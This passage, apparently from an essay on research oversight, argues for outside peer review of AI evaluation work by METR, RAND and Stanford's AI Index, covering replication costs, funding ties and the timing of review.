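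Cost keeps outsiders from repeating the rest of METR's work. METR paid most of its testers $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, according to Witkin. At those rates, repeating the 2,529 hours of human attempts behind the original paper would cost about $130,000 to $250,000 before bonuses. Each new AI model needs roughly another thousand test runs. A university group could afford this once with a grant, but would be unlikely to do it every time METR updates its chart.

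A government laboratory could do more. AISI, which already tests models, could examine METR's private tasks under a confidentiality agreement, choose a sample, and time its own experts on it. But AISI also funds METR, so a second laboratory without that tie would be better.

### When to add outside review

The case against waiting for a journal is that companies would have replaced the AI systems by the time a peer-reviewed value describing them came out. A reader who replied to Witkin's article argued similarly that, with AI moving this fast, it is better to publish a good first version and then work on the disagreements that matter most to decisions.

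This is a good argument for publishing new values quickly, but a much weaker one for leaving the method unreviewed. METR's basic method hardly changed between its first paper and the March correction, which gave referees time to examine it. Referees could assess the task suite, scoring rules and statistics once, and again whenever METR makes a major change. Between reviews, METR could keep publishing new values, noting which version of the method the referees had seen.

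Such a note would be informative now because METR moved to its larger task suite the month after the NeurIPS conference. The new suite was an improvement. According to METR, the top of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But an official who describes today's values as peer reviewed is relying on a review of the older suite.

Review before publication also helps with wording, which open data do little to control. For example, the conference version of METR's paper added "software" to the title, a change METR may have made on its own or because referees asked for it. The narrower claim came out nine months after the broad one, and the White House report still cited the launch post.

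Speed matters less for a one-off study like RAND's biological experiment. No later data point will correct its result, and few outsiders could repeat the work even if RAND named the models. RAND's own reviewers also missed the error in its terrorism figures. Such a study could have two or three reviewers with no tie to RAND, including a statistician. If a government needs the result sooner, RAND could release it as a preliminary finding and replace it when the reviewers have finished.

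The AI Index has a simpler option because it comes out once a year. Stanford could send each chapter to outside experts for review a month or two before publication and list them separately from the people who supplied the data. The report already names its contributors, so listing the reviewers would take little extra work.
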